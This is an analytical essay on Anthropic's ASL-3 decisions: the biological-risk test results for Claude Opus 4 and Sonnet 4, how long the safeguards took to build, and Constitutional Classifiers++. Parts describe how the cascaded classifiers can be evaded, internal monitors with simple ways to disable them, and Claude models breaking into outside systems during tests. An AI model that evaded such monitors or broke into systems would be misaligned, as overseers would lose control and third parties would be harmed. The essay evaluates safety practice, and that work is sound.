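Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic first checks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. A model qualifies if its effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, has increased fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. For such a model, Anthropic has to map the most likely threats, find strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skills even without its safety training, and forecast whether the results will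 change before the next round of tests. If this assessment shows that the model is far enough below the threshold, ASL-2 still applies.

The policy requires a margin because someone might improve the model after the tests, for example by fine-tuning it or stealing a copy and modifying it. Anthropic set no general figure for the margin. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is large enough, so the outcome depends on their judgement as well as the test scores.

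### The warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 on 24 February 2025, but the decision was difficult. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the early results were complicated enough that the teams running and reviewing the tests went through several rounds of criticism.

In one test, participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Outside contractors scored 24% on average with only the internet and 50% with a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, and one who used the model reached 91%. Access to the model roughly doubled the scores, but every plan had critical mistakes. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3, but warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would, and sped up its work on classifiers.

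After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and to start improving them in practice. Claude Opus 4 came out 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and kept it at ASL-2. The table compares the two models' main results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025).

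| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, average score (25% with only the internet) | See next row | 63% | 42% |
| Planning trial, score relative to internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virus-acquisition task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
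| Virus-acquisition task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | Expert judgement | Substantially more risk in some steps | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Matches the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
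| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |

For the planning trial, Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and put 8 to 10 people in each group. Deloitte graded the plans. The planning trial was separate from the earlier trial of a jailbreak.

Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 threshold, so the risk was acceptable by Anthropic's published criterion. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3, which was sensible for a trial this size. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points for each group. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6.

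The ratio also depends on the grading. When Deloitte updated its rubric between the two rounds of tests, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. That drop is larger than the gap between Opus 4's ratio and the threshold.

The upper threshold is harder to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which may not be a possible score. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative. This probably means an average score of 80%, the figure it had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because an 80-point gain from a 25% baseline would also exceed 100%.

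The virus-acquisition tasks are stronger evidence against Opus 4. They test whether the model can work through a long process by itself, including design and laboratory protocols. On one of them, Opus 4 scored 83%, above the 80% threshold that was supposed to rule ASL-3 in, but Anthropic said only that the results increased its level of concern. Anthropic could reasonably have argued that this score wasn't decisive, because it is a "max of 5" result, presumably the best of five attempts, and an attacker might not know which attempt to trust. But it did not make that argument about this test, and a rule-in threshold has little purpose if passing it doesn't determine whether ASL-3 is required.

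Other results suggested less risk. Opus 4 did no better than its predecessor on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's experts found that the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. But several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

All these tests concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own and relied on government partners for those subjects. It has not published the partners' results, so the public case for activating ASL-3 is entirely about biological weapons.

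### The less certain case for Claude Sonnet 4

Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both virus-acquisition tasks, a range that calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic correctly noted that the model remained below the rule-in line, but activation depends on whether a model is far enough below the threshold, and a score in the middle range doesn't show that.

Anthropic therefore had to rely on the planning trial and the experts. Sonnet 4's 1.70 was well below the 2.8 line, and Deloitte's staff found the model similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic said was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned more tests and did not expect them to change its decision. ASL-2 was probably a defensible choice for Sonnet 4, but Anthropic gave it more benefit of the doubt than it gave Opus 4.

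### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic also had to confirm that Opus 4 was far enough below CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic used three main tests.

On questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, both new models scored clearly below the lower threshold. Many of their answers exceeded it on the other two, though Anthropic found that models could sometimes do well by looking up published results instead of doing the analysis. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity also spent two days questioning versions of the model without safeguards, and found that it gave some help in at least one place, but no more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had.

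The conclusion is probably right, since an expert team needs much more from a model than a novice does, but each test is fairly weak. The engineering questions had no measured human baseline, and the questioning relied on one person. Two of the three arguments also depend on Opus 4 being similar to its predecessor. Anthropic warned that such comparisons can hide gradual progress toward a threshold, because each model may look only slightly better than the last.

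Anthropic also had to consider whether Opus 4 could automate AI research. The model solved an average of 16.6 of 42 difficult software problems, below the threshold of half. It passed another programming test, so Anthropic no longer considered that test useful for ruling out the capability. In an internal survey, all the researchers agreed that the model could not do the job of an entry-level colleague. Biology was therefore the only reason Anthropic activated ASL-3.

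### Why tests take longer near a threshold

Most of Anthropic's tests can only rule a capability out. If a model fails basic virology questions, it is unlikely to guide anyone through making a virus. But a model that answers them well may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. Once a model passes the quick tests, Anthropic needs expert assessments or trials with human participants, which take much longer to organise.

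Random variation also matters more near the line. Suppose Anthropic wants to confirm that a model's ratio in the planning trial is below 2.8. Let $d$ be the distance, in percentage points, between the average score with the model and 2.8 times the internet-only average. If scores in the two groups have standard deviations $s_M$ and $s_C$, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (s_M^2 + 2.8^2 s_C^2)}{d^2}$$

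This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. With an internet-only average of 25%, the line is at 70%. Sonnet 4 was 28 points below it, so a trial would need about 15 people per group. Opus 4 was 7 points below, a quarter of the distance, so a trial would need 16 times as many people, or about 240 per group.

These numbers depend on the observed averages being correct and the reported spreads being standard deviations. Even so, they help explain why a company that releases a model every few months might not get an answer in time. The RSP suggests finishing the tests and the decision within about a month.

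### Whether the caution was worth its cost

If Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, Anthropic ran classifiers that used computing power and blocked some biologists unnecessarily. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing its rewritten policy, describes the costs to the company as "reasonable". Anthropic could also reverse most of them by loosening or removing a classifier that caused too much trouble.

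Activating ASL-3 too late could have been much worse than activating it unnecessarily. Anthropic might have had to withdraw a model that customers already used, and it could not have recovered stolen weights. Suppose the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected were 100 times the expense of running the protections. If the protections prevented all of that loss, they would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but Anthropic's test results make it hard to argue that the chance for Opus 4 was as low as 1%.

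The same reasoning could justify ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, however, since Anthropic had already built the system. Anthropic applied the standard only to Opus 4, its strongest model. Running the same classifiers would have raised the cost of a cheaper model by a larger percentage, but Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the costs and benefits.

Ho and Berg, who analysed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI, thought activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 was "largely justified". They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, since written plans don't test tacit knowledge or access to a laboratory. But they agreed that the tests made the danger too plausible for Anthropic to rule out.

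Acting early had a drawback. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but by 2026 it acknowledged that its own uncertainty made for a weak public case. Being unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold is a good reason to add a safeguard, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to do the same.

### Who could switch the protections off

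Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2. This is a problem because Anthropic judges the tests and would also save money by removing the protections. Ho and Berg made the related point that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find.

The activation rule offers some protection against this, because Anthropic would have to show that the model is far enough below the threshold. But Anthropic described the condition more loosely in its launch announcement, where it wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. A model just below the threshold would meet that condition but not the one in the RSP.

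In the announcement, Anthropic also presented ASL-3 as a precaution that the policy "allows". That fits the decision it made after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but once the tests of Opus 4 failed to rule out the need for ASL-3, the policy required it. The distinction matters because a company can drop a voluntary measure at any time.

Anthropic had some internal and external checks, but none of them could force it to keep the protections on. A separate team criticised the test results, and the report to the decision-makers included the highest scores any version of the model reached during training. The American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 themselves and were to receive a lightly redacted copy of that report.

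Anthropic used its discretion cautiously when it activated ASL-3, since the planning trial had met its published criterion. But if the company isn't bound by a result below the threshold, it is hard to be sure that it would have to act on one above it.

Anthropic at least based its judgement on more evidence than most companies collected. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. A company that doesn't run these trials never has to explain an awkward result. Anthropic's rule counts missing evidence against the model, but it applies only to Anthropic.

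### What Anthropic decided afterwards

Anthropic does not appear to have settled whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. In February 2026, it wrote that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds, but that it remained substantially uncertain whether they had crossed them. Its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

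Meanwhile, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections. Opus 4.1 followed in August 2025, and the *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* covers tests to rule out ASL-4 and some additional automated tests for ASL-3. The main question for the Opus models was now apparently whether ASL-3 was still enough. Sonnet 4.5 also had ASL-3 protections, so the exemption for the cheaper Sonnet models did not last long.

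Once stronger models were on sale, finding that Opus 4 had been safe under ASL-2 would have made little practical difference. Anthropic also came to rely less on numbered levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on regular Risk Reports and outside review of them, and an appendix of notes on the ASLs. Outside review would partly address the objection that Anthropic judges its own models, but when the company introduced the requirement in February, it said none of its then-current models needed such a review yet.

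## Which parts took longest to build

Anthropic has not published a project plan for ASL-3, start dates for its parts or the number of people who worked on each, so the only way to estimate how long a part took is to compare dated documents, which gives rough limits. On this evidence, the security programme as a whole took longest, at about 22 months, and one of its main controls was still preliminary at launch. The classifiers are the best candidate for the slowest single safeguard, but the evidence for that is weaker.

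| Part | First public commitment | First reported prototype or test | Reported in place | Months between commitment and report | State at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | September 2023 | | May 2025 | 20 | In use, with an open question about short sessions |
| Classifiers | September 2023 | August 2024 | May 2025 | 20 | Running, for biological weapons only |
| Rapid response | September 2023 | November 2024 | May 2025 | 20 | Available, with tests on old attacks |
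| Offline monitoring | October 2024 | | May 2025 | 7 | Running, with no published results |
| Exemptions | September 2023 | | May 2025 | 20 | Available, with manual vetting |
| Two-party control | July 2023 | May 2024 (rollout under way) | May 2025 | 22 | In use for employees' access to weights |
| Device allowlisting | September 2023 | | May 2025 | 20 | In use, against less sophisticated malware |
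| Egress limits | | | May 2025 | | Preliminary |

The August 2024 date is when Anthropic announced the bounty on its prototype classifiers, and the November 2024 date is when Peng and colleagues published their paper on rapid response. Most of the other dates come from the first RSP, the October 2024 plan and the two May 2025 reports.

The figure is 20 months for five of the eight parts only because Anthropic made those commitments in one document and reported the results at one launch. The real durations probably varied a lot. Some work began before the commitment, since Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 of the RSP that it had already started on the security measures. Some work probably also ended before the launch. The Activation report refers to Anthropic's "continued use" of two-party control, which suggests that this control was already established.

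The result also depends on what counts as a commitment. Offline monitoring was the quickest, at seven months, if the count starts in October 2024, when Anthropic first described it as a separate layer. But Anthropic had already promised automated detection of misuse in general in version 1.0, and counting from then, offline monitoring also took 20 months.

A more cautious estimate counts only the time between two documents that both describe work in progress. Anthropic was implementing two-party control in July 2023 and still was in May 2024, so that took at least 10 months. It was researching classifiers in May 2024 and still testing an unreleased version in May 2025, so those took at least 12. The minimum for classifiers is therefore two months longer, whereas the table shows two-party control taking two months longer. These differences are too small to settle which took longer, but the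 classifiers were more likely to have been the bottleneck because Anthropic had no working method to start from.

### The state of the work after eight months

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the best account of the work in progress. It came out on 20 May 2024, eight months after the policy and almost exactly a year before Claude Opus 4. At that time, the Security, Alignment Science, and Trust and Safety teams were developing the ASL-3 standard.

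Anthropic saw "a serious need for further threat modeling" and reported that experts reasonably disagreed about which risks to prioritise, even for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It consulted specialists in many subfields and tried to quantify the threats, which helped it choose which scenarios to work on first.

Anthropic did not wait for complete threat models to resolve this uncertainty, which could have delayed everything else because developers need to know what a classifier should block before they can train it. It announced the bounty on its prototype less than three months later, and it still had no confident view about short sessions when Claude Opus 4 came out. Threat modelling therefore took a long time but did not necessarily delay the launch.

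The deployment safeguards were mostly plans, and Anthropic had not yet reported a prototype. It intended to scale up research on classifiers, run them at several points in a conversation, and patch jailbreaks as they appeared. It expected trade-offs between cost, user experience and robustness.

Security work was further along. After what Anthropic called "a surge of effort", about 8% of all employees worked in security-adjacent areas, and two-party control was one of the main things they were building.

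### Inventing the classifiers

The classifiers needed research before Anthropic could build a product around them. Anthropic announced the bounty on the prototype nearly 11 months after the first RSP. In 2023 it already used a simpler classifier to detect harmful prompts, but it had no system that could withstand experts looking for universal jailbreaks.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, argued in a personal essay published with the new policy that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He called the result "a partial success story". He believed Anthropic would not have reached the same level of robustness without something very much like the RSP, but he was "pretty uncertain" whether this was worth all the energy it took. He also had worse dangers in mind than novices with chemical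 and biological weapons.

Karnofsky knew the work well, but not all of it firsthand. He began advising on the RSP about a year after Anthropic adopted it and joined the company full-time in January 2025, so he missed much of the early research.

Rapid response and exemptions depended partly on the classifiers. Anthropic patches jailbreaks by retraining a classifier, and an exemption is useful only if there is a classifier to be exempt from. Their 20 months therefore overlap with the classifiers' 20 months and probably include some time spent waiting for the classifiers.

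Another company might build these classifiers faster because it could start from the published method. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that some other companies had implemented similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic's 20 months are therefore a poor estimate of how long another company would need, but they may be a better estimate for a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Making the classifiers deployable

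The prototype blocked far too much ordinary traffic for Anthropic to release it to customers. Anthropic took about five more months to publish a version with few false alarms, then about four more to launch a smaller and cheaper one. The engineering after the first prototype took more than nine months, nearly as long as it took to produce the prototype.

The two stages overlapped because the researchers were still improving the training data while they made the system cheaper. Even so, the dates suggest that a working demonstration came only about halfway through the work, so a developer that plans its schedule around the first successful experiment would probably finish late.

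Much of the remaining work was coordination. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic had to:

- build the classifiers into its production systems
- make those systems run smoothly and cheaply
- keep changing them as the classifiers changed
- deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked
- decide who should get an exemption
- get the cloud companies that sell Claude to run the same classifiers

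These jobs belonged to different departments with different managers. Many of the people whose help was needed had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thought that without a shared goal, some people would have prioritised the work and others would not, and that the system would have been weak as a result because it needs many things to go right at once.

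This work also included writing the Deployment Safeguards Report. Karnofsky, who helped write it, found that collecting all the information in one place made the biggest weaknesses much clearer. He also found the report useful later, because when someone proposed changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

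### Changing how every employee worked

Most of the security controls needed much less invention because, as Anthropic noted, many were already established practice elsewhere. The hard part was introducing them at a company whose researchers constantly run new programs and handle models.

In May 2024, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require "changing every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". Its security team spent significant time working with other teams, especially researchers, to avoid slowing them down. Two-party control was easier to introduce because staff in engineering, research, communications and finance already reviewed each other's work. A company without that habit might take longer, even with the same software.

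This kind of work is also hard to speed up. More computing power can help a research team, but every employee still has to learn the new procedures, and somebody has to fix the tools that stop working. That may explain why Anthropic started on two-party control before it published the RSP.

The staffing figures are difficult to interpret. Anthropic expected the 8% share of employees in security-adjacent work to grow, but a year later it reported 5.2% for security and security-adjacent roles. If both figures count the same jobs, the number of people in them grew only if the company's total headcount rose by more than 54%, which may well have happened. The lower share could also mean that the surge had ended or that Anthropic had changed its definition of these roles.

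Karnofsky thought the RSP had mixed success in improving security. He credited it with a concerted effort across the company and welcomed the extra security capacity. But much of the effort went into a few measures, especially egress limits, which he thought were "a pretty good bet", though open to debate. He worried that Anthropic may have underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack and not just the theft of weights. He was also no longer sure that protecting the weights was the best priority, and took some responsibility for having emphasised it.

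He also said people inside Anthropic were confused about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and Anthropic wrote that position into the policy eight days before the launch.

How long security took depends on which of these targets is used. Karnofsky thought the stricter target was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, so reaching it would have taken longer than 22 months. He thought Anthropic probably met the looser target even without measures like egress limits. If that was already true in May 2025, Anthropic may have finished the required security work before the launch, and the egress limits went beyond what the standard required. So 22 months is a fair figure for how long Anthropic had been working on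 security, but not for how long it takes to meet the standard.

The time spent building the egress limits can't be measured, because Anthropic first described them publicly at launch. They could have taken a few months or two years.

### How much the policy sped things up

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the RSP had worked as an "internal forcing function", pushing the company to build safeguards faster by making them a condition of launching models.

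The claim is plausible, particularly for the classifiers. They cost money to run and annoy some customers, so Anthropic had less commercial reason to build them than to protect its weights, which are valuable to the company. But both Anthropic and Karnofsky were defending a new version of the policy that kept the idea of public goals while dropping the commitment to pause, so they had a reason to praise the goals. We also can't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that had no RSP. Other companies have built similar classifiers, but this isn't clear evidence that Anthropic would have built its own without the policy, since Anthropic argues that the policy encouraged those companies too.

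Karnofsky thought the pressure came mostly from everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support, more than from the threat of a pause. In his account, anyone who endangered the goal met resistance and might have to answer to someone senior. If he is right, another company could get much of the benefit by publishing an ambitious goal, without promising to stop if it fails. However, Anthropic's staff built the ASL-3 safeguards under a policy that included that promise, and Karnofsky acknowledged that it was an open question whether the new goals would be as powerful without it.

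He also thought such pressure works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks proved achievable, but he found that the urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned to ASL-4, whose goals were abstract and daunting. The speed of the ASL-3 work is therefore weak evidence that a similar promise would produce the next level of safeguards on time.

### If the threshold had come a year earlier

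In 2023, Anthropic correctly forecast that ASL-3 might apply "in the next year or two". It took effect after 20 months, but if it had done so between months 12 and 16, the safeguards would have been late. At month 12, the company's only reported classifier system was the prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and it did not report a more practical system until month 16.

Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that its tests of Claude 2 suggested "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" for ASL-3. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

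In May 2024, a year before Anthropic was unable to rule out the need for ASL-3, it had no reported prototype of the classifiers and no reported test of rapid response, and it was still rolling out two-party control. If it had been unable to rule out ASL-3 then, under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy the security gaps would have stopped training, and the missing classifiers would have prevented any use of a finished model, even internally.

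If the work had then gone at the speed it actually did, Anthropic would have had a prototype after about three months, a system with few false alarms but a high running cost after about eight, and the launch system after 12. Eight to 12 months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the delay to a general release. Anthropic might have shortened the delay by moving more people to the problem, as it sped up its classifier work after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It might also have released the model earlier to a few vetted customers. The dates don't show how much time either option would have saved.

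The company's tests might not have given enough warning to avoid this delay. Version 1.0 aimed for tests that would trigger before a model reached the real threshold, with a safety buffer of six times the effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time in months before growth uses up the buffer is

$$t = 12 \, \frac{\ln 6}{\ln g}$$

With fourfold growth a year, $t$ is about 15 months, and with tenfold growth, it is about nine months. These growth rates are illustrative, and the real warning would usually be shorter because a model could pass the trigger before the next test. The classifiers took at least 12 months to build, so waiting for a test to trigger before starting work would have been risky. Anthropic designed the buffer to let training continue safely during testing, not to provide time to build safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted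 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

Anthropic published its warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 87 days before it released Claude Opus 4. It was ready because it had started work on the classifiers at least nine months before that warning.

It is unclear whether Anthropic would have accepted a delay of eight to 12 months. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models were below the later thresholds, for which it had no adequate safeguards, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Anthropic would probably have faced the same pressure over the CBRN-3 threshold in May 2024. The test results for Claude Opus 4 were ambiguous enough to support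 either decision, and Anthropic chose caution when the safeguards were almost ready, whereas the same choice a year earlier would have meant a much longer delay.

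## What was unfinished at launch and what became of it

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards before it had finished building them. In its two May 2025 reports, it admitted three kinds of gaps: work in progress, risks it had decided to accept, and material it kept from the public. The table lists each gap and its status in October 2026, as far as outsiders can tell.

| Kind | Gap in May 2025 | State in October 2026 |
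|---|---|---|
| Work in progress | Exceptions to security controls, and ways around them | Cannot be judged |
| Work in progress | Poor visibility of how quickly staff resolve exceptions | Cannot be judged |
| Work in progress | Preliminary egress limits | Cannot be judged |
| Work in progress | Slow cycles for finding and treating risks | Open |
| Work in progress | More automation to come | Under way |
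| Work in progress | More outside review to come | New rules, little sign of use |
| Work in progress | False positives | Lower overall, unclear for biologists |
| Accepted risk | Short interactions | Open |
| Accepted risk | Weapons other than biological ones | Smaller, as chemistry now appears to be covered |
| Accepted risk | Incomplete assurance | Open |
| Withheld | Detailed threat models | Mostly still withheld |
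| Withheld | Documentation for partner platforms | Apparently still withheld |

None of these gaps has clearly closed. Anthropic has made the most visible progress on its classifiers, while its security work is the hardest for outsiders to follow.

### The remaining security work

In the Activation report, Anthropic said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls. An exception might let one team run programs that the allowlist would otherwise block. Each exception gives an attacker another way in, so a control with many of them protects much less than its description suggests. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were, so readers cannot tell whether the number has since fallen.

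Outsiders also can't tell how far Anthropic has lowered its egress limits. Isolated networks might eventually follow these limits, but Anthropic wrote in May that it was sceptical such networks would be feasible within one to two years. It said this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals introduced in 2026. This makes good egress limits more important, but the Roadmap contains no goal for them.

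Anthropic put its effort into many smaller improvements instead. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key security upgrades by 1 July 2027. It delayed the first phase of some experimental security projects from May to September 2026 to free up people for this work. This is close to what Karnofsky wanted when he worried about neglect of the "unsexy" side of security. Anthropic therefore expects to be doing major work on its internal defences more than two years after it activated ASL-3.

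Anthropic also wanted to shorten the time from introducing a risk to discovering and treating it. An incident in April 2026 suggests that discovery is the slow part. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the contractors' route had been open for several weeks. If "several weeks" means three, the 90 minutes were about 0.3% of the total exposure, so a faster response would have made almost no difference.

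Nobody took model weights or customer data in that incident, so it isn't evidence that the protection of the weights failed. But it is a bad sign for the company's ability to notice misuse. Anthropic had a similar problem outside its own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic noticed the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

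There is more evidence of automation. thezvi reports that Anthropic now uses Claude models to check records of Claude's work inside the company, and that its researchers read roughly 50 of the resulting cases a week. The system mainly looks for misbehaviour by the AI, but some of that misbehaviour, such as attempts to weaken the company's security, also matters for protecting the weights. Anthropic acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. By January 2027, it also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour by employees as well as models. That could help against the insiders whom the ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover.

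Anthropic has expanded its rules for outside review more than its use of such review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but it did not request one for the August report. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires such a review only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. An outside organisation must check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. In some outside testing, a staff member of the research organisation METR attacked the internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

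### A cheaper successor to the launch classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., ICLR 2026) describes Anthropic's main progress on false positives. The new system is meant to be harder to fool than the earlier classifiers while blocking fewer harmless requests and using much less computing power.

The earlier output classifier had no access to the user's prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and the answer together and updates the score as Claude writes. Running a capable classifier of this kind on every conversation takes a lot of compute.

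To reduce the cost, they put a cheap classifier in front of it. The cheap classifier checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. If the cheap stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive stage costs $c_2$, and the system escalates a share $e$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much compute per exchange as a classifier that checks everything, and the second stage uses as much as that classifier. If the first stage escalated 1.5% of exchanges, the system would use one-fortieth of the compute. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that nearly all of the saving comes from leaving most traffic to the first stage.

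This design also lets the first stage flag exchanges on weak evidence, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. Out of a million harmless exchanges, for example, the first stage could escalate 15,000 and the second could clear all but 500 of them. But the second stage only checks escalated exchanges, so it can't correct the first stage's misses, and an attacker who reliably fools the first stage gets past the whole system.

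The cheapest classifiers in the paper are linear probes, which use calculations that Claude has already done. As Claude processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent its internal state. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's score $z_t$ and its average $\bar z_t$ over the last $M$ tokens are

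$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad \bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Here $w$ contains the learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering the probe. Otherwise, each token in a long answer would be another chance for a false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the training objective. Instead of penalising every token equally, which made harmless openings look suspicious, the new loss gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

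$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big)$$

The label $y$ now applies to the whole exchange, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier loss. In a harmful exchange, the probe now has to give the harmful part a high score, while its scores on the polite introduction matter little. In a harmless exchange, the highest scores are the most likely to cause false alarms, so training reduces those most.

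A probe may also detect things that a separate classifier misses. For Claude to answer a disguised question usefully, its activations probably have to reflect what the question is really about. A separate classifier processes only the text and may miss the real subject. The two therefore tend to make different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues combine their scores. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each version of Claude.

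The Deployment Safeguards Report mentioned classifiers on model internals as something Anthropic might try if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to patch. Within about eight months, the company's researchers had made them central to the new design.

The complete system used one-fortieth of the computing power of the baseline exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. The baseline was not the launch system, so the 40-fold reduction doesn't show how much computing power Anthropic saved in practice. The refusal rate is about a third lower than the earlier production system's 0.073%, but it is an average over all traffic, so biologists may be refused at a different rate.

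Cunningham and colleagues also reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The result is therefore compatible with a large improvement in robustness but can't establish one. Outside researchers, including government testers, have since found universal jailbreaks for classifiers of this general kind.

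Anthropic's internal red-teaming has also improved. The Roadmap sets a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of bug bounty participants combined. October 2026 results from the company's automated attack system suggest that it is close to meeting this goal early.

### Whether biologists are better off

The average refusal rate can fall while the classifiers become stricter about biology. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that could also help make weapons. The Next Web reported that the company had loosened the biology safeguards on one public model earlier in the year. Both reports could be true, since Anthropic may have launched a model with strict safeguards and then relaxed them after complaints.

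Better classifiers may not remove the problem entirely, because people with legitimate and dangerous purposes can ask the same questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A question about how such a toxin works could come from a drug developer or from someone who intends harm, and sophisticated attackers know how to present their work as ordinary research. If the text alone doesn't show the difference, Anthropic has to consider who is asking, which is why the exemptions matter so much.

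### Other weapons and short sessions

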